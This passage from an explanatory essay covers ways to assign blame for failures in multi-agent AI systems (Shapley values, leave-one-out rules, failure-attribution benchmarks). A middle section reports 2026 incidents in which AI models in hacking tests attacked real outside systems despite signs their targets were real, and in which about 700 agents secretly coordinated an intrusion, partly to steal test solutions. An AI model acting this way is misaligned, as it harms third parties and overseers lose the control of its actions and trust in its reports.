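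| What the judge had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only, in one reading | 51% | 16% |
| Full record, in one reading | 62% | 28% |
| Full record, with tools to search it | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full record, search tools and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Seeing what each agent had read before it acted helped with attribution much more than replaying the run did. Who&When records only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs. Some of the uncertainty in its labels may come from missing information.

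The replay also can't show that a suspected step made failure inevitable, only that a local problem has gone away. The judge corrects the step and checks only the next three steps, because corrections often failed to rescue the whole task.

On Who&When, judges found the step at fault most often when they read the log one step at a time. On TraceElephant, they did better when they read the whole log at once (28.1%) than when they read it step by step (16.7%). Chen and colleagues suspect that TraceElephant's longer logs overload a judge that reads step by step. The rule for assigning blame could also produce this reversal, because a judge that stops at the first error will tend to name the agent that made a mistake rather than the one that later failed to catch it.

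### One failure under both rules

Suppose a research agent makes up a company's founding date. Two steps later, a verifier that is supposed to check such facts approves the date, and the final answer is wrong. The run would have succeeded if either agent had done its job.

If we count each lapse as a cause and score failure as 1, the interaction between the two lapses accounts for the entire outcome of 1, because neither causes a failure alone but the two together do. The table also shows a run in which two agents make unrelated mistakes, each enough to spoil the answer, and no agent has the job of checking.

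| Rule | Invented date | Missed check | First unrelated mistake | Second unrelated mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Who&When) | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Last missed recovery (TraceElephant) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two verdicts on the invented date correspond to two orders of adding the lapses. If we add them in the order they happened, the invented date changes nothing at first, because a working verifier would catch it. The missed check then completes the failure, so the verifier gets the blame, which is TraceElephant's verdict. In the reverse order, the invented date completes the failure, so the agent that invented it gets the blame, which is Who&When's verdict. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each agent gets half the blame.

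When two unrelated mistakes would each make a run fail, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure. Neither mistake is therefore decisive, and Who&When's definition identifies no agent at fault, though a judge required to name one will still do so.

The verdicts on the invented date lead to different repairs. Under the earliest-error rule, a developer would work on the research agent, perhaps by making it cite a source for every date. Under the missed-recovery rule, the developer would work on the verifier and might give it a search tool. The leave-one-out effects show that either repair would have been enough, so the developer can choose the cheaper one. Under the Shapley value, the developer would divide the effort equally. An equal split could be a fair way for two suppliers to share the cost of the failure, but it is a poor way to plan repairs, because one complete repair would have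 saved the run and two half-finished ones might not have.

The differences grow when a developer adds up verdicts over many runs. Suppose a team has five research agents and one verifier, and each research agent invented a fact in 20 of the team's 100 failures. The earliest-error rule assigns 20 failures to each research agent and none to the verifier, although a better verifier could have prevented all 100. The missed-recovery rule assigns all 100 to the verifier. It would do the same if one research agent had invented 90 of the 100 facts, so the developer couldn't tell from the totals that this agent was unusually unreliable.

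The leave-one-out totals are 100 for the verifier and 20 for each research agent. They add up to 200, twice the number of failures, but each is the number of failures that repairing that agent alone would have prevented.

### When experts disagree

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failed run often has no single correct label. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, which appeared in March 2026, keeps the annotators' disagreements. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure, giving a reason and a better action for each.

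| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

Pairs of experts disagreed up to about 60% of the time. In one example from the paper, an analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first and marks the step where they started writing code. Another thinks starting with code was fine and marks a different step. The analysts disagree about the baseline, meaning the action that should replace what the agent did, so they use different value functions.

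That explanation probably doesn't cover every lone mark. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert would mark harmless slips that a lenient one ignored, and some marks may be wrong. The benchmark doesn't re-run the system with the proposed actions to tell these possibilities apart.

MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them, and a judge has to reproduce the ranking. The judge reads the log three times, and its ranking is based on its answers from all three readings. On a standard score for rankings, where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.44 on runs of hand-built systems and 0.79 on the shorter runs of automatically built ones. Random rankings got 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came from insisting on one answer, not from any weakness in the models. Their evidence doesn't establish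 this, because a ranking score gives partial credit, so 0.44 can't be compared with finding the exact step 14.2% of the time.

Ranking by votes is also a drawback for debugging because it puts the most obvious mistakes first, when a subtle mistake that only one expert noticed may have mattered more.

On other tasks, experts agree much more about which single step caused the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labeled each of 486 failures. Their agreement on the critical step (Fleiss' kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1) was 0.91 for 400 runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for 86 long coding runs that averaged 120. Ambiguity therefore varies a lot with the task, and a single label may work well where everyone knows what the agent should have done.

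Agreement about a step doesn't show that the step caused the failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting coding agents from points inside failed runs and estimating the chance of success from each point. Four leading models had labeled the step they considered the first mistake in the same runs. For 66% of their labels, the estimated chance of success did not fall at the named step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. One of the newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and another did so in 10 of 10.

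This is the best evidence so far that judges often name symptoms, or mistakes that didn't matter. But measuring drops in the chance of success also builds in a rule for splitting credit, because it credits steps in the order they happened, as FACTOR does. Suppose the run with the invented date was almost certain to succeed until the agent invented the date, and the verifier normally catches 90% of such errors. The chance of success falls from about 1 to 0.9 when the agent invents the date, and from 0.9 to 0 when the verifier misses it. The verifier therefore gets about nine tenths of the blame, while one that catches only 10% of such errors would get about one tenth.

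Of 100 invented facts, the good verifier misses 10 and gets 0.9 units of blame for each, while the bad one misses 90 and gets 0.1 for each. Both total 9, even though the bad one let through nine times as many errors. Drops in the chance of success can locate the turning point of a run, but adding them up over failures is a bad way to compare agents.

### Injecting a single error

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by causing the failure themselves. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, start with a successful run, replay it exactly up to some step, inject an error there and let the system continue. If the run now fails, they label that step as the one at fault. They built 12,326 failed runs this way from 26 benchmarks.

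Since the original run succeeded, the injected error looks like the only cause of the failure. If it is, its leave-one-out effect, first-in effect and Shapley value all equal the whole failure. Under every splitting rule, the error then gets all the blame. This agreement makes the label convincing, but it also means these runs can't test how well a judge handles faults that interact.

Some of the runs may have a second cause. If the injected error is an invented date and a verifier then misses it, both mistakes were necessary for the run to fail. The run is labeled with the injected step, but under TraceElephant's rule the verifier's step would be at fault. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. Chance can also affect the outcome, because the steps after the injection are generated anew. A system that often fails from that point might have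 failed without the error.

*VERSE* (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into 297 successful runs. Two faults at once turned 81.0% of runs into failures, more than either fault alone. This doesn't establish a synergy, because two independent faults that would ruin 50% and 60% of runs separately would ruin 80% together.

Injected errors can also be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that looks at one step at a time and so can't compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. Given the agent's reasoning, it found the injected step in 100% of runs from one system in Who&When Pro and 95% of runs from another. GPT-4.1 read entire runs from the first system and found the injected step in 58.8% of them.

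In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the injected error, a side effect of how the researchers resumed the run. Models trained on these labels scored 99.7 to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those scores fell by 31 to 99 points, even though the error stayed in the same place. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly solved. Both systems with the giveaway wording are single-agent, so some of that success may come from recognising how an injected error reads.

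The AFTraj benchmark mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. Xu and Gao found that the word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 tie on it, for opposite reasons.

| Failures | Word counts, one step at a time | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 injected | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| 55 natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The kind of task explains some of this gap, since all the coding failures are injected and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of tasks. Even so, a developer who wants to debug natural failures should give little weight to a score on injected ones.

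### Shapley values for agent teams

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, use Shapley values to look for a single culprit. They first estimate each agent's importance to the team as its Shapley value, then simulate how the run would have gone if that agent had performed normally:

bottleneck score = Shapley value × (simulated outcome − actual outcome)

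The score is zero unless the simulated outcome counts as a success. The full system, which has a separate procedure for locating steps, found the right step in up to 36.2% of cases.

For the invented date, if each agent's importance is ½, both agents score ½ × 1, so the formula doesn't identify which one is at fault. For the two unrelated mistakes, correcting either agent alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Multiplying by the effect of one correction therefore makes the formula miss these mistakes, as leave-one-out does. It also assigns more blame to important agents. Suppose one agent has an importance of 0.5 and correcting it would raise the chance of success by 0.6, while another has an importance of 0.2 and correcting it would guarantee success. The scores are 0.3 and 0.2, so the developer would start with the less useful repair.

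*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) builds its value function by having the same agent repeat a step and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts, with a Shapley estimate when steps interact. Its baseline is what the agent would usually do, whereas Who&When's is a correct action. This works well for a chance mistake. But if the research agent invents the same date every time, repeating its step changes nothing, so the agent gets no blame for the error.

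Re-running is expensive, and a judge usually has to grade each new run. With A for the invented date and B for the missed check, the research agent's Shapley credit is

½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

The correct entries are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and each agent gets ½. If the judge wrongly grades the run with only the missed check as a failure, v(B) becomes 1. That one error lowers the research agent's credit to 0 and raises the verifier's to 1. If a judge gets 10% of grades wrong at random, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the four entries is wrong. For a team of three, which has eight entries, the chance is 57%.

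Grading many runs for each combination makes the credits steadier but doesn't correct them. With 10% random errors, the averages settle at 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and each agent gets 0.4. The ranking is still right because errors are equally likely for every combination. It might be wrong if the judge reacts to visible mistakes, like the judges that found fault with successful runs. If a judge fails 20% of the runs in which the verifier was careless but the answer was right, v(B) averages 0.2, and the verifier gets 0.6 while the research agent gets 0.4.

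Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, assign credit without re-running anything. A language model reads one transcript and traces each scored part of the final answer back to the statements that support it. The researchers then find the smallest groups of agents whose statements are enough to support that part, and split the credit for it by Shapley value. In their example, agent B supplies the key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer directly from B's version. B and E are sufficient without C, so they each get half the credit and C gets none.

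On medical questions with a team of three, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents, because it handled one run instead of seven. The two methods' credits had a rank correlation of 0.814. The method still depends on a model's judgement, but the errors now come from the map of which statement supports which. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that a transcript has one true map, though they report that different models' maps led to similar credits.

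The method is better suited to assigning credit for good answers than blame for bad ones. If a verifier approves a date that the research agent invented, tracing the date would lead only to the research agent, because the verifier added nothing to the answer. The paper reports that some agents contribute little content but do a lot of damage when they fail.

### One culprit or several

The main argument for blaming a single agent is that one early error can cause the later ones. If a search agent writes too narrow a query, the agent that reports "no results" has done nothing wrong, and correcting the query fixes everything that follows. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises developers to blame the first upstream failure that the log supports, because blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". A single label also gives developers somewhere to start and makes judges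 easy to score.

This is persuasive when the later error follows from the earlier one, but the missed check doesn't follow from the research agent's error. The verifier had everything it needed to catch the invented fact, and correcting the research agent would leave the verifier just as likely to miss the next one.

Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, argue that more than one agent can be at fault, because some failures, such as poor coordination or contradictory statements, are visible only across several agents' work. Their method first identifies the kinds of error in the whole run and then the agents responsible, and it can name more than one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) similarly labels a set of steps that contributed to each failure. *AgentAudit* (2026) reports a primary cause along with any secondary ones, which gives the developer a place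 to start without leaving out the verifier.

Shared blame has its own problem, because the penalty for blaming every agent can be too small. Xu and Gao tested this on Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to identify the full set of faulty agents. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5%, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

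A list of the agents at fault also doesn't show whether a developer has to repair all of them or just one. The list has two names both for the invented date, where one repair is enough, and for the two unrelated mistakes, where both repairs are necessary. A developer who can re-run the system can find out by trying each repair separately and then both together, several times each.

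## Security incidents with several necessary causes

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. As with the invented date and the missed check, several things had to go wrong together. But here the company that trained the model and the organisation that ran the test could also be blamed, and one case has led to a lawsuit.

### The causes Anthropic named

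In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. Each model's exercise was to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. In seven runs, the models left the exercise and acted against outsiders' systems.

A configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet. All four prompts stated that there was no internet access, and none listed the systems in scope. The models kept going despite signs that their targets were real. Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. It calls the models' behaviour "a second failure".

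In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. A model has a reasonable excuse for attacking what it believes is a simulation if its instructions said it was offline. Anthropic changed its view after testing whether the models' belief was reasonable and whether it explained their actions.

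The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the system was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. The mistaken belief therefore had a leave-one-out effect close to zero at that point. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and that its conduct was reckless.

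Blunter messages did work. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was live on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when placed right before its next step, and in 40% when placed three turns earlier.

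Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model acted on the company's system in replays.

| Information added | Acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system refusing access | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

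For this model, the missing statement about permission mattered a great deal. Having a way to give up mattered for an internal research model whose original target had shut down partway through the exercise. When the researchers gave it permission to stop if the environment broke, it abandoned the exercise in every replay that started from the shutdown, but in only 40% of those that started later, while it was working out whether the internet was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times, but the stop command didn't work.

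All these replays start partway through a run, when the model may already be heading towards an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour may carry over from the earlier steps.

### Two accounts that are both true

Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security", as TechSpot reported, but also conceded that its models are not "perfectly aligned". These explanations are compatible if the open connection and the model's conduct were both necessary, like the inputs to an AND gate. Each would then have a leave-one-out effect equal to the whole incident.

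The Shapley value gives each cause half the credit. But the exercises ran without the filters that block hacking requests in Anthropic's released models, and Anthropic found that those filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Counting the missing filters as a third necessary cause reduces the configuration error's share to a third, and adding the missing statement about permission in the Opus 4.7 case reduces it to a quarter. An organisation could therefore shrink its own share by listing more necessary conditions, though its leave-one-out effect would stay at 1.

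Whether the model was necessary depends on which other model is used as the baseline. At the decision that Mythos 5 faced, Claude Opus 5 declined to go on in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. Choosing Mythos 5 over Opus 5 therefore raised the chance of going ahead by about 77 percentage points. At a decision from the research model's incident, the research model and Opus 5 each declined in at most a few replays, while the older Opus 4.6 declined in about 85%. An investigator could therefore blame the research model by comparing it with Opus 4.6, or clear it by comparing it with Opus 5. These replays covered only a single turn, so they are weak evidence of what each model would have done over a whole run.

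The model's conduct also has causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had some early exercises in respecting boundaries. It released the version without them, partly because its employees found that version more usable, and now says leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The cause "a misaligned model" therefore includes a decision by the developer as well as the model's behaviour during the incident.

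### Replaying the UK incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer who was not part of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet and that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The open connection was necessary for the harm but far from sufficient, so the entry for "connection open, Mythos 5 running" is a probability of about 0.21.

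AISI also found causes on its own side. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set some tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI had not realised that it needed to tell the models not to deceive people.

A record of the incident gives only one entry in the value function. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues estimated several more in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. They applied up to 16 edits, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

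When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

These results fill in most of a table for two causes, the missing evidence and the missing prohibition:

| What the summary lacked | Share of samples in which the attack continued |
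|---|---|
| Evidence and prohibition | 1 |
| Prohibition only | 1 |
| Evidence only | not measured |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The two omissions together account for 0.88, but the Shapley split depends on the missing entry, which is for the prohibition without the evidence. If the prohibition would have worked equally well alone, that entry is 0.12 and omitting the prohibition gets all 0.88. If the model would have ignored the prohibition without the evidence, the entry is 1 and each omission gets 0.44. The first split is probably closer, because Anthropic's scope reminders often stopped the same model without added evidence, although that was in a different incident. One more set of replays, with only the prohibition added, would determine the split.

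The researchers also changed the model. In the replays, six of the seven models they compared often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the share of runs in which a model tried to complete an attack on an outsider was:

| Developer | Model | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
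| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Replacing Mythos 5 with either Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.5 removes the same 60 points, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. With GPT-5.5 as the baseline, the effect attributed to "a misaligned model" is therefore partly a measure of capability.

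Recognising the test may also explain part of the difference. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the newer models' better conduct comes from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

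### One operator and 700 agents

In a much larger incident, also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR estimates that 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

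The test contributed to the incident. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The following illustration borrows the figure of 700 from METR, but the rest is invented. Suppose an attack happens only if an operator runs a badly isolated test and at least k of 700 interchangeable agents take part. To find the operator's Shapley value, add the 701 causes in random order. The operator completes the attack if at least k agents have already joined. The number of agents ahead of the operator is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 700, and 701 − k of those numbers are large enough, so

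operator's share = (701 − k) / 701

The agents divide the remaining k/701 equally.

| Agents needed (k) | Operator | All 700 agents | Each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.14% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.02% |
| 350 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.07% |
| 600 | 14.4% | 85.6% | 0.12% |
| 700 | 0.14% | 99.9% | 0.14% |

The operator does the same thing in every row, and its leave-one-out effect is always the whole attack. Each agent's leave-one-out effect is zero until all 700 agents are necessary, when it becomes the whole attack. Marginal contribution behaved similarly among cooperating agents with a threshold.

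Regrouping units changes Shapley credit here, as it did for words and tokens. If the 700 agents count as a single cause, the operator's share is one half for any k. If they are grouped by model, with 665 copies of one model and 35 of the other, the operator's share is two thirds when k is 35 or less, one half when k is from 36 to 665, and one third when k is higher.

The operator's share also depends on who counts as a possible participant. If 350 agents are needed and all 1,200 on the message board could have taken part, the operator's share is 851/1,201, or 70.9%, instead of 50.1%. Adding agents who can replace one another reduces each agent's share and increases the operator's.

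Nobody knows what k was in the real incident. A few agents made the discoveries that the others built on, which suggests that k was small. But METR also thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. The agents weren't interchangeable either, since one sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Replays could narrow down k, but METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and restricted after the incident.

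### Making a difference and failing a duty

If all 700 agents are necessary, the operator's share is 0.14%. That share measures only the difference the operator made, so it would be odd to conclude from it that the operator did almost nothing wrong. If the operator had a duty to isolate the agents, it broke that duty in the same way whether the attack needed one agent or 700. Likewise, an agent whose absence would have changed nothing still joined an attack.

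An action can break a rule without affecting the outcome, as when the driver ran the stop sign, or affect the outcome without breaking a rule. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented the harm in both Anthropic's and AISI's incidents involving Mythos 5, but the connections raise different questions of duty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that Anthropic's incidents followed from a misconfiguration, whereas AISI had given the model access deliberately. An investigator would ask whether anyone at Anthropic had checked the settings, and whether it was reasonable for AISI to give a model that much freedom.

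Anthropic's assessment mixes the two kinds of claim. "Proximate cause" is a claim about effects. The statement that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail" is a standard of conduct, and the model can fall short of it even if a correct configuration would have prevented the incident. Since a model can't pay damages or change its own training, its developer bears that responsibility, and Anthropic accepts some of it by calling its training decision a mistake.

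AISI's replays measure effects, but *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) also states a duty. It says that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". By that standard, AISI was at fault for its incident however badly Mythos 5 behaved.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke in on their own to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's report of OpenAI's account. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Both accounts cover what the agents did and why, but neither settles what duties OpenAI had to others. METR had also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so its findings about 700 agents don't clear the company.

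California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, depends on what OpenAI had a duty to do. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Calling the attack a "result" is a causal claim, but calling the safeguards "inadequate" compares them with a standard, and calling the attack "foreseeable" is a claim about what the company could have known.

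On that last point, METR's timeline shows that agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems in late June. OpenAI investigated in early July, paused some evaluations while it dealt with the weakness, and approved a restart on 7 July, days before the attack. California could argue that the June access was a warning, and OpenAI could reply that it had acted on it. Neither argument changes the operator's share in any row of the table.

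Duty can still affect the calculation, because an analyst measuring an operator's contribution has to choose a baseline, meaning what the operator should have done instead. In the AISI replays, the attack continued every time with the original summary. AISI's choice therefore raised the chance of a real attack from that point by 100 percentage points if it should have cut the connection, and by 88 if it should have kept the connection but supplied the evidence and the prohibition.

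## Whether any splitting rule is principled

In the illustration with one operator and 700 agents, the Shapley value gave the operator anywhere from 0.14% to 99.9% of the responsibility for the same conduct. A correct rule could still give answers that look this strange. The best argument that one rule is correct is a theorem showing that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of the usual properties: efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity.

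### How four axioms leave one rule

The proof splits the table of outcomes into simpler tables that add up to it. The table for the field with fertiliser and irrigation splits into three. In the first, fertiliser adds 3 tonnes whatever else is present. In the second, irrigation adds 1 tonne whatever else is present. In the third, the pair adds 6 tonnes together and neither adds anything alone. Every table of outcomes can be split this way, with one simpler table for each group of causes, where the amount added is the group's interaction.

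Additivity makes a cause's credit the sum of its credits for the pieces. Take the piece for a group S of s causes, which yields I(S) if the whole group is present and nothing otherwise. A cause outside S never changes that outcome, so the dummy property gives it zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal credits. Efficiency makes those credits sum to I(S), so each member gets I(S)/s. Adding up the pieces gives

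credit of A = sum of I(S)/s over all groups S that contain A

This is the Shapley value, and no step left any choice.

The proof is short but relies heavily on additivity. Fertiliser alone adds 3 tonnes and irrigation alone adds 1, so they aren't interchangeable, and symmetry doesn't constrain the split for the field as a whole. Symmetry applies only after additivity has separated the last 6 tonnes from these individual effects. A proportional rule uses the individual effects to divide those 6 tonnes, which is exactly the information the separation discards.

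### Dropping one axiom at a time

If an analyst gives up symmetry, the other three axioms allow any fixed division of each interaction among its members. The best-known family of such rules, the weighted Shapley values, gives each cause a positive weight chosen in advance:

share of an interaction = cause's weight / sum of the members' weights

If fertiliser has twice the weight of irrigation, it gets 4 of the 6 tonnes, for credits of 7 and 3.

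Unequal weights can fix some awkward results. When software split "raining" into two tokens, the word's credit in "raining cats and dogs" rose from 5 to 8. Giving each token half the weight of a whole word brings the word's total back to 5. If an attack needs an operator and all 700 agents, giving each agent 1/700 of the operator's weight raises the operator's share from 0.14% to one half. But the weights have to come from outside the table, and an analyst who thinks that tokens or individual agents are the natural units can defend equal weights just as well.

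Giving up efficiency instead leaves the semivalues, the family of weighted averages that includes most rules for valuing training data. One more requirement singles out the Banzhaf value: merging two causes into one must not change their combined credit. Suppose each member of an interaction among s causes gets a fraction b(s) of it. Merging two members leaves an interaction among s − 1 causes, so

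2 × b(s) = b(s − 1)

If a cause that acts independently keeps its whole effect, then b(1) = 1, and the fractions for larger groups must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

Without additivity, proportional rules become possible, but the credits depend on whether the analyst divides each season's harvest separately or adds the seasons up first. Suppose the field has a second season in which fertiliser adds 1 tonne, irrigation adds 3, and the two together add 4. Dividing each season's harvest proportionally gives fertiliser 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 tonnes and irrigation 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. Adding up the seasons first gives separate effects of 4 and 4 and a joint effect of 14, so each gets 7. The Shapley value gives each 7 tonnes either way.

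### The axioms in a machine

Shapley wrote his axioms for players who share the proceeds of a game, and some of the reasons for those axioms are weaker when credit is divided among attention heads.

Efficiency matters to partners because they have a fixed sum of money to divide. A network has no such sum, so nobody loses money if the credits add up to 130% of the effect. The axiom is still useful for tracking how much of the effect is left to explain. If an analyst has scored 20 heads and their credits add up to 60% of the effect, the remaining 40% must come from components not yet scored. Leave-one-out effects don't allow that inference.

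Symmetry protects human players from favouritism, but attention heads don't need that protection. Applying symmetry to a machine means dividing credit using only the table of outcomes. This is sensible when the analyst has no other information, but analysts often have more. The benchmarks of failed agent runs break symmetry when they attribute a failure to the earliest decisive error or the last missed recovery, because they use the order of events and the agents' assigned roles.

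The dummy property is the hardest to dispute. If a component makes no difference in any combination, there seems to be no reason to give it credit.

Additivity is the most doubtful of the four. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) defends it for systems made of independent processes whose results add up, since an analyst can then score each process separately. The paper also argues that a method should preserve whatever additive structure a function already has. Both arguments work well when the quantity being explained really is a sum. For example, if a researcher tests a head on 1,000 prompts, additivity guarantees that its credit for the average outcome equals the average of its credits on each prompt.

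But the uniqueness proof also applies additivity to pieces that may not match any real part of the system. For the two pumps that share a pipe, the pieces are 10 litres from pump A, 8 litres from pump B, and a process that removes 8 litres whenever both are running, though nothing in the system removes water. The argument is stronger for the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, because that model has a separate term for its interaction. For a trained network, usually nobody knows whether the pieces correspond to anything the network computes.

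Accepting all four axioms doesn't settle which method to use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) reduces a large class of attribution methods to three choices: which behaviour to explain, how to remove features, and how to combine the results. Conditional SHAP, KernelSHAP and Causal SHAP all explain a single output using Shapley weights, but they can disagree because they remove features differently. Gevaert and Saeys say that how to choose a method objectively is an open problem.

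### Uniqueness for continuous functions

The theorem covers causes that are either present or absent. Prices and pixels can take many values, and Sun and Sundararajan worked out the conditions under which only one rule still qualifies. They keep additivity, dummy and efficiency, and require that relabelling the variables not change the credits. They also require that credits not depend on the variables' units or zero points, and that raising a variable not earn negative credit if the output never falls as that variable rises.

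They prove that exactly one method meets these conditions for functions that are sums of terms, where each term is either a product of different variables or a function of a single variable. Their example is a firm's spending on an imported good, which is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The leave-one-out effects are 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5. The unique method gives about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which total 86.

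For these functions, the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree. Outside this class, more than one rule satisfies every condition on the list. For example, these two methods both do, yet they divide x²y differently, as the section on input features showed.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later separated the part of the problem that has a unique answer from the part that doesn't. They prove that, for a given baseline, a function can be written in only one way as a sum of interactions that satisfy four modest conditions. One is that a group of inputs has no interaction if varying them doesn't change the function's output while all other inputs stay at the baseline.

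Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider smooth functions that equal their Taylor expansions. They show that if an additive method also behaves continuously as the expansion gets longer, it depends entirely on how it splits single terms such as x²y. Splitting by exponents gives integrated gradients, and other splits give other methods. The mathematics therefore determines the interactions, but people must choose how to divide each term. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that this choice depends on the goal.

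### Limits on what a score can predict

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be useless for this. These methods all satisfy efficiency, which the paper calls completeness, and a weak form of additivity.

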